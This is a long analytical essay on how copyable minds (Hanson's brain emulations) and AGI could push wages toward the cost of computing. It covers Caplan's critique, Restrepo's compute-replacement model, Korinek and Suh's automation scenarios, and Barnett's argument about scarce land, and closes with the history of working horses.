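Suppose a city has three uploaded contract lawyers and the going wage is $200 an hour. Ana will let a copy of herself work for no less than $100 an hour, Ben for no less than $40, and Chloe for as little as $12. At $200, lenders fund copies of all three, and the wage falls as the new lawyers compete for clients. Ana and Ben each refuse further copies once the wage drops below their minimum, but Chloe's copies keep coming until it reaches $12. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, because clients order more contracts when they are cheaper, but most of the lawyers are copies of Chloe. Many of the original lawyers have left the trade.

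The argument holds even if most people find Chloe's choice appalling. It requires only a few people like her, enough that they cannot all agree to keep wages up. Hanson states the same two assumptions in a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted by Econlib, that enough emulations are willing to be copied and that they have not organized to avoid competing.

Hanson measured these wages per unit of work, not per hour. A lawyer who wants $20 an hour and drafts four contracts an hour charges $5 per contract, while one who wants $10 an hour and drafts only one charges $10. Lenders would rather copy the first lawyer, so copying favors people who are both able and cheap, not necessarily those who would put up with the worst conditions.

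Wages could also fall in trades that no upload has practiced. If no surgeon volunteers for scanning, a lender can pay for a copy of Chloe to train as a surgeon, as long as surgeons earn enough to repay the cost. This would take longer than copying a trained surgeon. Hanson expected other delays too, because every job is a little different and people learn most of what they need by watching and working with colleagues.

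Hanson calls the resulting wages "Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. That has not happened in rich countries over the last two centuries, because output grew faster than population. The number of emulations could grow as fast as factories made hardware for them, which might be much faster than people can raise children.

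### How low the wage could go

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson divided the lowest lasting wage into three parts:

wage per hour = hardware and power + (training cost ÷ total hours worked by all the copies) + whatever extra payoff keeps two suppliers competing

In a hypothetical case, hardware and power for each copy cost $5 an hour, far below the thousands of dollars that a detailed emulation would cost today, and training an excellent tax lawyer costs $1 million. If 1,000 copies each work 10,000 hours, the training cost is spread over 10 million hours and adds $0.10 an hour. The wage is $5.10 an hour plus the extra payoff. A human lawyer who worked 10,000 hours after the same training would have to earn $100 an hour to cover the training cost alone.

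Scarce talent would therefore lose most of its value. Brilliant lawyers now earn more than average ones partly because they are rare, but once minds could be copied, the best lawyer could be as common as any other. Hanson expects employers to respond by hiring more emulated lawyers and fewer emulated janitors, since the lawyers would no longer cost much more.

The extra payoff matters because training a mind costs far more than copying it. Once two suppliers have each trained a tax lawyer, either can win clients by cutting its price, and a price war could take the wage down to $5. Neither would then recover its $1 million. A supplier that expects this will not train a lawyer, which would leave the other with a monopoly. If the two suppliers split the 10 million hours equally, each must earn at least $0.20 an hour above the hardware cost to break even. Hanson compared this with the software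 business, where companies charge well above the cost of another copy to pay for development.

In a small specialty, the training cost would still be noticeable. If the world needs only 20,000 hours a year of advice on an obscure shipping law, and the training is out of date after a year, $1 million of training adds $50 to the cost of each hour. Copying would therefore lower pay most in occupations where many people do similar work.

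Hanson's estimates of the margin between wages and running costs are loose. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, predicted that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 people had been scanned and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds were available. If those costs were $5 an hour, wages could be as high as about $20. Bayesian Investor (2016), in a review of the book, complained that it does not make clear whether emulations would earn 1% or 50% more than subsistence. A commenter on the review, apparently Hanson, guessed that 10% would be typical. The difference would matter much more to an emulation than to a person who needs $20 an hour to live and competes with workers who cost $5.10 or $5.50.

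### What *The Age of Em* adds

The book describes what a society of emulations might look like. Most would be copies of about 1,000 people, chosen because they are unusually good at the available work. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. Employers would know the clans by name, and clans would train, advise and vouch for their members. According to the book's *Introduction*, employers would usually copy whole teams, whose members would work, socialize and retire together.

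Many workers would be copies made for a short task, which Hanson calls "spurs", and would last only a few hours. If hardware costs $5 an hour, an emulation that works eight hours and rests for 16 costs $15 per hour of work, because it needs hardware for all 24 hours. A spur that starts rested, works for eight hours and then ends costs only $5 per hour of work, but whatever it learned is lost. Some spurs might instead retire and run very slowly, which costs little. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work, and expects emulations to think of ending one as forgetting an afternoon rather than dying.

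Hanson also assumes that cost rises in proportion to speed, so a mind running twice as fast costs twice as much per hour of real time but the same per hour it experiences. Emulations would cluster into speed classes, with bosses and programmers in the faster ones. The typical emulation would run about 1,000 times faster than a person and experience about 82 years in a month. Running at that speed would require hardware far faster than today's.

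### The estimate of monthly growth

In the book's forecast, the economy would double about once a month, making it about 4,000 times larger after one year. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* puts the current doubling time at about 15 years.

The slow supply of new workers limits economic growth today. Factories can produce more machines fairly quickly, but new workers take decades to grow up, and each extra machine adds less output when there are too few workers to run it. If factories could also produce workers, labor and machines could grow together. The rate of growth would then depend largely on how long factories take to make another set of factories and computers.

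Hanson gives two arguments for the monthly figure, quoted by Econlib. The first concerns a 3D printer that could print about half its own parts in three days. If it could make the rest as quickly, it would copy itself in about a week, but if the rest took ten times as long, it would need about five weeks. The second argument is that growth became much faster when farming replaced foraging, and again when industry replaced farming. A third jump of similar size would give a doubling time between a week and a month.

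The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, found neither argument convincing. He argued that zoning laws, other regulations and shortages of natural resources would slow construction, and that any essential task emulations did badly would have to wait for ordinary people. Later, on Econlib (2016), he added that monthly doubling would require overcoming an "accelerating series" of bottlenecks, and that he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the annual growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that someone could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city or nation able to dominate the world by growing faster would have a strong reason to remove the obstacles.

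Caplan is right that the evidence for a one-month doubling time is thin. Two earlier jumps in growth are a very small sample, and the printer does not make the advanced chips that emulations need, which come from factories that currently take years to build. But his own limit of doubling the growth rate seems too low if factories could produce labor.

The wage argument holds if the supply of copies grows faster than the demand for their work, even without monthly growth. If chips stayed scarce, their rental price would rise and wages would rise with it, but the chips' owners would receive the increase.

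### Caplan's docile workers

Caplan's other main criticism is about who would be copied. Hanson predicts how emulations would marry, worship, make friends and form political groups from how people do these things. But Caplan asked why employers who could choose a thousand people out of billions wouldn't choose the most "robot-like", humble workaholics, who have little personal life and serve without complaint. If they did, patterns drawn from ordinary people would be little help in predicting how emulations behave. Caplan wrote for Econlib that emulations would differ only modestly from other kinds of AI.

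Caplan (2016) expected most emulations to be effectively slaves. Most people would not regard them as human, so the law would not protect them. An employer could also learn exactly what a mind was capable of by running a few dozen copies under threat of death, then punish any later copy that did worse. Past slave owners lacked this information, so if they set a quota too high, they would have punished people who were already doing their best. Caplan's example of fear motivating difficult work was the Soviet scientists who built Stalin's nuclear weapons.

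Hanson accepted that emulations might be somewhat more submissive than today's workers. But he noted that men in the US, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours of work a week between 1820 and 1850, and that we can still understand them by analogy with ourselves. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, he added that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots. In *The Future of Slavery*, also on Overcoming Bias, he reviewed research on slavery, found little emphasis on docility, and concluded that threats of pain suit simple work such as picking cotton better than work that needs judgment.

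Low wages would also leave little profit in slavery. If a free emulation earns $5.10 an hour and its hardware costs $5 an hour, an owner who pays it nothing gains at most $0.10 an hour, which must also cover training and guards. Supervision would be awkward too. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, noted that a human owner who checked on fast emulations once a day would leave them alone for years of their own time. At 1,000 times human speed, they would experience almost three years between checks.

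The two economists tried to measure how much of the book depended on this dispute. Caplan checked claims from five random pages and judged about 80% of them wrong. Hanson went through the same list and counted 63%, and said the figure would fall to 31% without the objections that assumed robot-like minds. These are two people's judgments of a few dozen claims, but they suggest that docility accounts for about half of the disagreement.

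Neither Hanson nor Caplan had evidence about workers like these. Most of Hanson's research on motivation covers people who are free to quit, and Caplan's best example is a single weapons program. Employers could find out by copying both docile and independent minds and keeping whichever did better work in each job. Caplan is probably right that this would make many of the book's social predictions unreliable. But his criticism does not weaken the prediction about wages, because a docile worker accepts a lower minimum than Chloe and a slave has no minimum. In both cases, the price of the work falls to the cost of running and training the copies.

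### Sameness, cartels and laws

Copies of one person tend to make the same mistakes. If two different lawyers each overlook a dangerous clause 10% of the time, independently, both will miss it only 1% of the time. Two fresh copies of the same lawyer may both miss it nearly 10% of the time, so the second copy adds almost nothing as a check. Hanson acknowledged in 1994 that a lack of variety would be a disadvantage in creative trades, but he thought it could be an advantage in contract law, where clients might value a large supply of standardized workers with a shared reputation. In his later book, teams combine people who think differently.

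Employers would therefore want several clans in most trades, and perhaps many in research or the arts. This variety would not protect wages by itself, because each of these minds could also be copied. A clan could keep its pay high only if it offered something no other clan could supply and limited how many copies it made.

Clans might well try to limit their numbers. Hanson suggested that some families of copies would decide centrally how many to make, so that no single copy could flood the market. A commenter on Overcoming Bias doubted that such agreements would last, because someone would have to enforce them. If a clan demanded $20 an hour when its costs were $5.10, one copy could leave and offer to work for $15, and lenders could copy it until its copies filled every job. A court could prevent this if the law gave the clan control over copying, much as copyright does for a publisher.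 The clan would still have to compete with other clans. Clans could plausibly form a cartel in a trade with two or three suppliers, but this is much less plausible in a trade with hundreds.

Governments could restrict copying or set a minimum wage. In Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, the bioethicist James Hughes supported limits on working hours and on the number of uploads. Hanson answered with an example in which hardware for an upload costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. A business that needs 10,000 workers would pay $1 million a year to hire them legally. Its founder could instead make 10,000 hidden copies of himself for $10,000 a year plus the cost of hiding the computers, and none of the copies would complain. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every computer worldwide that could run an upload efficiently.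 Hanson doubted that regulation could raise upload wages to more than ten times their unregulated level.

Hughes agreed that enforcement would have to be global but disagreed that it was hopeless. Employers already evade minimum wage laws, and governments respond by improving enforcement, which cheap automated monitoring could make easier. Hanson's example also assumes extremely cheap hardware. An emulation that needed thousands of advanced chips would be hard to hide, so a limit on copying could work for the first few years, then become harder to enforce as hardware improved. A successful limit would keep wages up by preventing most copies from being made, but employers could still use AI instead.

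### Which steps apply to AI

Part of Hanson's argument applies only to emulations. Only an emulation needs a volunteer, a loan in its own name and enough income to make its life seem worth living. Clans, retirement and workplace friendships also depend on human psychology. Because an emulation starts with a full range of human abilities, it could move into almost any job its original could have learned.

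Prices come under this pressure whenever a worker can be copied cheaply and at least two suppliers compete. AI meets both conditions, and its owners don't have to find anyone as willing as Chloe. Companies already compete to supply models of similar ability, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The lowest lasting price for an hour of AI work has the same three parts as Hanson's wage. Training a model for $1 billion would add $0.10 to that hourly price if its copies did 10 billion hours of work.

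Hanson also made a version of this argument without emulations. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models computers that at first do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage. Human wages rise in this phase because the computers mostly complement human work. As computers take over more jobs, they can replace human work more than they complement it, and wages can then fall as fast as computer prices. Hanson chose emulations for the book because he thought other AI was far away. He told io9 that researchers had covered only 5–10% of the distance to human ability in 20 years. That pace implied another two to four centuries, which now looks much too long.

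The book predicts that the labor share of income would rise if emulations earned wages, even though each worker would be poor. If AI comes before emulation, as now seems likely, the labor share will fall, because AI receives no wage and whatever customers pay above the cost of computing goes to the companies that own the models.

AI's uneven abilities also limit this effect for now. If a model cannot do a project, a thousand copies of it will usually fail too. Claude Fable 5.2 still fails at more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and running more copies would do little to lower the price of the projects it fails.

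## What unaltered people would earn if computers could do every job

Even if AI could do every job a person can, people might still find paid work. Economists who have modeled this disagree mainly about how much that work would pay. In Hanson's model, wages eventually fall as fast as computer prices. In Restrepo's, wages level off and the average wage ends up no lower than it would be without AI, but almost all income goes to the owners of computers.

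### Wages that follow the price of computers

In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers take over jobs one by one, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. Doing one job well makes the others more valuable, as a good chef is worth more to a restaurant with good waiters. The wage then depends on how many jobs are left and how productive the whole economy is:

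wage = a constant × (share of jobs that people still do) × (output per person)

If computers take over the first quarter of jobs while output per person doubles, wages rise by half (0.75 × 2 = 1.5). Later, the loss of jobs matters more. In one of Hanson's examples, computers go from doing a quarter of jobs to three quarters in four years, while output per person grows 22% a year, or about 2.2-fold in total. People's share of jobs falls to a third of what it was, so wages drop by about a quarter.

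Once computers can do any job as well as a person, the wage depends on what a computer costs. A machine worker has to earn enough to cover the interest on its price and the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper:

yearly wage = price of a machine worker × (interest rate + yearly rate at which the price falls)

If a machine worker costs $100,000, the interest rate is 5%, and the price of new machines halves every two years (a continuous fall of about 35% a year), the owner must earn $40,000 a year from the machine to cover interest and depreciation. Two years later, a new machine costs $50,000 and its owner needs to earn only $20,000 a year from it, so no employer will pay a person more than that for the same work. Wages would keep halving every two years and could fall below the cost of a person's food and shelter.

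With figures that Hanson considers conservative, total output would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Wages would still fall because the number of machine workers would grow even faster than output. Wages would rise with output only if people kept spending a steady share of their income on services that only humans can provide.

### Paying people for the compute they save

Restrepo's model starts from a simple equation for each kind of work:

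work done = people + (compute ÷ α)

Here α is the amount of compute that replaces one person. If α is 10^16 FLOP/s for bookkeeping, a firm with three bookkeepers and 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s of compute does the work of eight bookkeepers. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, which is the model's definition of AGI, and that total compute grows without limit.

The model divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, so if the amount of it stays fixed, either the economy stops growing or the work becomes infinitely valuable. Restrepo says it likely includes producing energy, feeding people, delivering goods and doing science. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality, customer support and judging court cases.

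Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may keep doing some of it alongside them. Suppose instead that only people ran the power grid. Output can grow without limit, because ever more compute could do every kind of work. But the number of grid operators is limited, so either a shortage of power would stop growth or the value of an extra operator would rise without limit. Long before that, moving some compute from other work to the grid would become profitable. This argument does not apply to supplementary work, so some of that may still be done only by people.

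After this point, compute and people no longer multiply each other's output. They simply add up:

output = A × (compute + compute that would replace the people in automated work) + output of the remaining human-only work

A is the amount that one more unit of compute adds to output. A person whose work would otherwise take ten units of compute frees those units for something else, and so earns 10 × A. People in work still done only by humans earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute, because otherwise employers would automate that work too. Supplementary work can therefore provide steady jobs, but its pay can't keep rising with the economy.

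### What the limit would be in dollars

If 10^15 FLOP/s of compute rents for $2 an hour, a job that needs 10^16 FLOP/s can pay at most $20 an hour, and a job that needs 10^18 FLOP/s can pay up to $2,000 an hour. Restrepo cites 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP/s as the range for the computing power of a human brain, so the model alone does not determine whether people would be poor or very well paid.

Real prices are somewhat higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers were paying $2.74 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. AI models typically reach 5–30% of peak speed, so a job that needs 10^16 FLOP/s would take 33 to 200 H100s. At $2.74 an hour each, that would limit pay to roughly $90 to $550 an hour.

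For work that AI can already do, the limit may be far lower. An engineer who could do only the hour-long programming tasks that GPT-5 completes for $1 to $10 would struggle to charge more than that per hour. But most engineers can also do things that AI cannot, and in Restrepo's model the limit depends on the worker's task that would take the most compute to replace.

If computers could do every job, pay would depend on how hard a job is for a computer, which can differ greatly from how hard it is for a person. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) notes that a basic computer can add two numbers in a single operation, while seeing and walking take a great deal of computing. A plumber might therefore earn more than an accountant.

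Better software would not necessarily lower wages. If it halved the compute needed for every job, each person's work would replace half as much compute, but each unit of compute would produce twice as much, so maximum pay would stay the same. If it halved the compute needed for accounting alone, accountants' maximum pay would fall by almost half.

### How small labor's share could get

In Restrepo's model, labor's share of income can be no larger than people's share of the economy's total computing, where each person counts as the amount of computing needed to replace them. If 10 billion people each count as 10^16 FLOP/s, they total 10^26 FLOP/s, and the maximum labor share would fall to 1% when the world's computers reached about 10^28 FLOP/s.

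Restrepo puts computers' current capacity at 10^21, so it would have to grow ten-million-fold, or double about 23 times. At one doubling every 1.7 years, the recent rate for the performance per dollar of AI chips, that would take about 40 years, or less if spending on chips kept growing. The 10^21 figure comes from a 2023 estimate and is probably too low, since the chips OpenAI uses to run its models provide about half that much. But a starting point ten times higher would save only about three doublings.

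If replacing a person took 10^16 FLOP/s, all the computers in Restrepo's estimate could replace only 100,000 people, so labor's share could stay high for a long time after the invention of AGI. If AGI needed as little computing as GPT-5 does, the share could fall much sooner.

### Why total wages hold up in the model

Restrepo also concludes that wages as a whole would be at least as high as in an economy without AI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines a zone where people work as they did before.

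Suppose a representative 1% of workers could produce $1 billion of goods a year in this zone. If the AGI economy paid them only $800 million, they could leave and produce $200 million more than the economy would lose. But in a competitive economy that already produces as much as possible, moving workers cannot raise total output, so their wages must total at least $1 billion. This applies only to a representative group, so people with particular skills can still lose a lot.

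The zone also needs land and energy. If data centers would pay $500 million a year for the zone's land, moving the workers there would produce a net gain of only $500 million a year, and their combined wages could fall to that amount. Restrepo accepts this limitation but thinks AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), commenting on the chapter in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would gain even without such shortages. They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. They add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the tasks that needed the most expertise.

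An example from Korinek and Suh shows how much the starting point can matter. Their economy has ten times as much machinery as labor, measured by the work each can do. As more tasks can be automated, the remaining human tasks become a bottleneck, and wages peak at nearly seven times what they would be without automation when machines can do about 83% of tasks. By the time machines can do 91%, wages have fallen about 85% from that peak, back to where they began. Restrepo's guarantee would hold in this economy, but it would be little comfort to people who had come to rely on the peak wage.

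### Whether compute would keep getting cheaper

Hanson and Restrepo both tie a person's pay to the price of the computing that would replace that person. They differ on whether this price keeps falling relative to the price of food and other goods.

In Restrepo's model, doubling all the inputs doubles output. Once compute can do all the essential work, the thousandth data center adds as much output as the first, so the rental price of compute never falls below A. If chips get cheaper to make, data centers become more profitable and investors build more of them. The economy then grows faster, but a person's pay doesn't change. Hanson's model has diminishing returns, meaning that output less than doubles when all the inputs double. Each additional machine worker adds less output than the one before, and investors keep buying them until the value of what each one adds has fallen to match its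 price.

Hanson's assumption makes sense if something other than labor and compute, such as land, is in fixed supply. Thompson and colleagues think this is likely and mention rare earth minerals. The argument that wages would keep falling therefore depends largely on a shortage of such an input.

New technology could raise wages again. Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research, so technology improves as compute grows and makes all work, including people's, more productive. If compute grew 30% a year and technology 10%, output would grow by about 40% a year and wages by 10%. Wages would double every seven years or so, but labor's share of income would still shrink toward zero. Korinek and Suh also find that automating research can make wages grow again after they collapse.

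### What comparative advantage guarantees

Noah Smith's 2024 essay for Noahpinion uses comparative advantage to argue that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. As in the earlier doctor and engineer example, owners of scarce compute would use it where it earns the most and leave other jobs to people. Growth would make customers rich enough to pay well for human work. If income per person reached $10 million a year, Smith suggests, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

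Smith expects compute to remain scarce partly because chip factories are hard to build. Their cost has doubled about every four years, while energy prices have changed little, so the difficulty must be specific to making chips.

The essay *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* replies that the idea relies on simplifying assumptions that don't hold with strong AI. The standard example, for instance, has two countries, each with a fixed number of workers. In *We Wont Be Missed*, the slides for a talk on the same model, Restrepo uses bread and wine to show what happens when one side keeps growing.

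Suppose 100 people can each make one loaf of bread or one bottle of wine a day, and a computer can make ten loaves or five bottles. The computer is faster at both, but in the time it takes to make a bottle, it could bake two loaves, while a person could bake only one. People therefore have a comparative advantage in wine. If there are ten computers, they might bake 100 loaves a day while the people make 100 bottles.

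If a million computers all bake, the economy has ten million loaves and still only 100 bottles. Wine becomes so expensive that owners switch some computers to making it. Each computer that switches makes five bottles instead of ten loaves, so owners keep switching computers until the price of a bottle falls to two loaves. From then on, a person who makes one bottle a day earns two loaves a day, however many more computers anyone builds.

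Because of comparative advantage, people in this example still have work and earn twice as much as they would by baking their own bread. But the wage stops growing, and two loaves may not be enough to live on, particularly if people also have to outbid computer owners for land.

In this example, a computer produces ten loaves a day no matter how rich its owner is, so Smith's point that a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI doesn't show that wages would rise. Smith could still be right if people kept inventing more valuable things for each computer to do, as in Restrepo's version with scientific research. That kind of progress would raise wages, but comparative advantage alone does not produce it.

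### Rising wages with a falling labor share

Labor's share of income can fall while wages rise. If wages go from 60% of a $100 income to 50% of a $150 income, they rise from $60 to $75.

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, calculates when more AI would lower wages and when it would lower labor's share of income. Both depend on how readily employers replace labor with AI, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 2 means that when AI becomes 1% cheaper compared with labor, employers use about 2% more AI for each hour of labor. In Yango's model, more AI lowers labor's share if the elasticity is above 1, but lowers wages only if it is above about 3.

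At an elasticity of 2, adding 10% more AI raises output per worker by 1.38%, which by itself would raise wages by the same amount. But AI also replaces some labor, which reduces labor's share of income by 1.03%, so wages rise by 0.35%. If AI were a perfect substitute and started with the same share of income, replacement would lower wages by about 2.1%, and wages would fall by about 0.7% overall. These figures are for a fixed amount of other machinery and buildings. If investors later added more of both, wages would be higher.

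Yango considers an elasticity above 3 implausible because most estimates are below 1 and even the high ones are about 1.3. But those estimates are for labor and ordinary capital, such as factory equipment, so they are a poor guide to software that can do a whole job. Direct estimates for AI are scarce. By definition, AGI could replace people in every task, which would push the elasticity far above 3. Yango's result is therefore most useful for the years before AGI.

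The historical record is also reassuring mainly about partial automation. Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate in *Resolving the automation paradox* that the falling labor share accounted for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They conclude that labor's share in the US and 11 other industrialized countries is still above the level that would maximize wages, so more automation should raise pay. But in their model, too, wages fall if labor's share drops below that level.

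Average wages can rise while some workers' wages fall sharply. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into three groups. Wages grow faster than the economy for those who help build AI, and in line with it for workers such as nurses and managers, whom AI helps but does not replace. Workers whom AI can replace, such as routine coders and translators, earn less in absolute terms even though total output rises, because their pay falls with the price of AI.

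That price can be well above the cost of computing. If one company had a monopoly on AI and charged more for it, employers would replace fewer people and the wages of replaceable workers would fall less. But output would be lower, leaving less money to compensate those workers.

### Sudden and gradual transitions

How quickly wages fall may matter to workers as much as how far. In Restrepo's model, the speed depends on whether a lack of better software or a lack of compute limits progress.

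Suppose bookkeepers earn $80 an hour, can do no other work, and could each be replaced by ten units of compute. If each unit already rents for $2 an hour but no software can do bookkeeping, their pay holds until someone releases software that can. It then drops almost immediately to $20. If the software exists but each unit rents for $15 an hour, replacing a bookkeeper costs $150 an hour, so no firm does it. Firms begin replacing bookkeepers when the price of compute falls to $8, and pay then falls with that price, reaching $20 when compute reaches $2. Bookkeepers end up with the same wage in both cases, but the gradual decline gives them time to train for other work.

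Thompson and colleagues think the shortage of compute could last a long time. The performance per dollar of ordinary microprocessors improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004, but by only 8% a year in 2008–2013. They also cite research which found that people would remain cheaper than computer vision for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

Recent evidence weakens this argument. AI chips have improved much faster than ordinary microprocessors did, and the cost of using AI has fallen faster still. The critics gave ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, as an example of a skill that might need vastly more compute. The best AI had scored 16% on it, while people averaged 62%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) reports a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The critics' more general point, that Restrepo assumes compute will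 grow without explaining who would pay for it, still holds.

Both limits seem to apply now. Customers have been paying more for H100s than they did a year ago, which suggests that compute is scarce. But one new version of Claude more than doubled the share of freelance projects that the model could complete, and a jump like that could make pay fall suddenly.

### When wages might collapse

Korinek and Suh describe the transition as a race between automation and investment. Automation lowers wages by leaving people to compete for fewer tasks, while investment raises them by adding machinery that makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. They simulate four versions of this race.

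| Scenario | How fast machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | They grow nearly as fast as output, at roughly 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
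| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some always remain | They collapse early and start growing again around year 9 |

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that the 20-year deadline is the upper end of the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave for the arrival of AGI. In the AGI scenarios, after wages collapse, a person earns only as much as a machine that does the same work. Smith describes this as "a sudden collapse in human wages, but not a complete collapse".

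If some tasks always remain for people, wages depend on how fast machines take over tasks. With Korinek and Suh's figures, wages eventually grow as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year, and wages grow fastest when that share is 9%. Above 18%, investment cannot keep up and wages collapse. The 18% limit is the rate at which machinery can grow in the long run in their simulations, which is very optimistic. If machinery could grow by only 5% a year, machines would have to take over less than 5% of the remaining tasks each year for wages to eventually grow.

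For comparison, the share of freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index that the best AI could not complete fell from 97.5% in October 2025 to 58.7% in November 2026, a drop of about 40%. Freelance projects are a small part of the economy, and employers have not automated every task that AI can do. But the drop shows that AI can improve much faster than these limits in at least one kind of work.

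Slowing automation could prevent wages from collapsing. In the baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would start slowing automation in year 14. Wages would then keep rising, but the economy would eventually produce only a tiny fraction of what it could have produced otherwise.

Even a temporary collapse could do lasting damage. Smith imagines AI taking over medicine and then moving to more valuable work a decade later, when people would again be the better choice as doctors. By then medical schools would have shrunk or closed, and training new doctors takes years.

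## Scarce land and energy, and income without wages

Wages level off in Restrepo's model partly because people and computers are the only scarce inputs. If land or energy also ran short, wages could keep falling, possibly below the cost of a person's food and shelter. Meanwhile, the owners of land and machines would grow rich, so a person's living standard would depend mostly on what they owned or what the government paid them.

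### Why scarce land would lower wages

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from a standard formula for output. A simple version is:

output = T × R^0.3 × (people + machines)^0.7

T is the level of technology. R is the supply of land, or of any other input that investors cannot add to. Each machine does the work of one person. Landowners receive 30% of income, and the rest goes to people and the owners of machines. The wage is what one more worker adds to output:

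wage = 0.7 × T × (R ÷ (people + machines))^0.3

Suppose a country has a million workers who each earn $50,000 a year, and companies add 999 million machines. The workforce is now a thousand times larger, but the amount of land is the same. Since 1,000^0.3 is about 8, the wage falls to about one eighth, or $6,300. Technology would have to improve about eightfold to bring the wage back to $50,000.

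Total output rises 126-fold, and so does the rent on each acre. If growing one person's food takes half an acre that used to rent for $100 a year, that land now rents for $12,600 a year, twice the wage. Barnett describes a similar outcome, in which landowners earn more from computers than from crops and some people cannot earn enough to eat.

When all workers are human, wages cannot stay below subsistence forever, because hunger reduces the number of workers until pay recovers. Machines remove this floor because companies can keep adding them until the wage barely covers a machine's energy and upkeep. Barnett expects that energy and upkeep to cost less than keeping a person alive, since a machine that never tires or loses concentration can do more work with the same energy.

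Ordinary equipment and buildings might be the scarce input for a while. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, but doubling the US railroad network would take extensive planning and many permits. If AI workers multiplied much faster than railroads and factories, each worker would add less to output, and wages would drop. The shortage would probably be temporary, because AI could help build whatever was missing.

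### How far wages would fall

The result depends heavily on how much land matters and whether its supply is fixed. The table shows how the example above changes under different assumptions about both.

| Owners of scarce inputs receive | Supply of scarce inputs | Wage after a thousandfold rise in workers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of income | Fixed | $6,300 |
| 30% of income | Grows tenfold | $12,600 |
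| 30% of income | Grows a thousandfold | $50,000 |
| 5% of income | Fixed | $35,400 |

The last row is closest to today's economy. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, say that about 5% of world income goes to natural resources, with few signs of an increase. At that share, the workforce would have to grow by a factor of 10^18 to cut wages to an eighth. But the formula keeps the share constant, and the share could rise as land became scarcer. Trammell and Patel expect the share to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world, though they think it may stay low for a long time.

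Energy is easier to expand than land, at least until no sites remain for new power plants. Restrepo expects AGI to expand the supply of both, but adds that wages and land rents together would rise even if it did not. In the example, rents come to $2.7 trillion a year. If the million people owned the land equally, each would receive $2.7 million, compared with $21,400 before the machines arrived.

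Better technology could also keep wages up. If the number of workers doubled every year and landowners received 30% of income, technology would have to improve by 23% a year to keep wages from falling. If landowners received 5%, improvement of 3.5% a year would be enough. Tabarrok (2025) points out in *What About The Horses?* that wages have risen even as the human workforce has grown enormously, because technology and investment grew faster.

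Barnett agrees that this could continue for many years after AGI, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stopped improving, adding machines would again lower wages. This is a good argument about the very distant future but weak evidence about this century. Barnett guesses a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125. Those dates don't follow from the formula, because they depend on how fast machines multiply and technology improves.

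Machines could displace people without anyone starving. Each new generation of chips makes machine workers cheaper, while a child still needs about as much food, space and care as before. As machines bid up the price of land, couples might decide they could not afford a home with room for children. The human population would then shrink while the number of machines kept growing.

### What happened to horses

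Barnett's prediction resembles what happened to working horses. The economist Wassily Leontief drew this comparison in 1966, according to the LessWrong essay *Learning more from horse employment history*. For most of the nineteenth century, new technology did not reduce the demand for horses. Railways wiped out competing coach services, such as those between Liverpool and Manchester, which fell from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the use of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

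Tractors, cars and trucks gradually took over nearly all of this work. The number of horses in the United States had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960.

Comparative advantage did not save horses from being replaced by tractors. In the essay's example, a horse can plow one acre a day or haul five tons for a mile, while a tractor can plow five acres or haul 50 tons for a mile. A horse that plows one acre frees the tractor for a fifth of a day, enough to haul ten tons for a mile. If that hauling earns $2 and the horse costs $3 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

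Cheaper feed didn't save horses either. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. The essay's author suggests in the comments that stables, veterinary care and the farmer's time stayed expensive. People could have the same problem if AI made food and medicine cheap but scarce land made housing more expensive.

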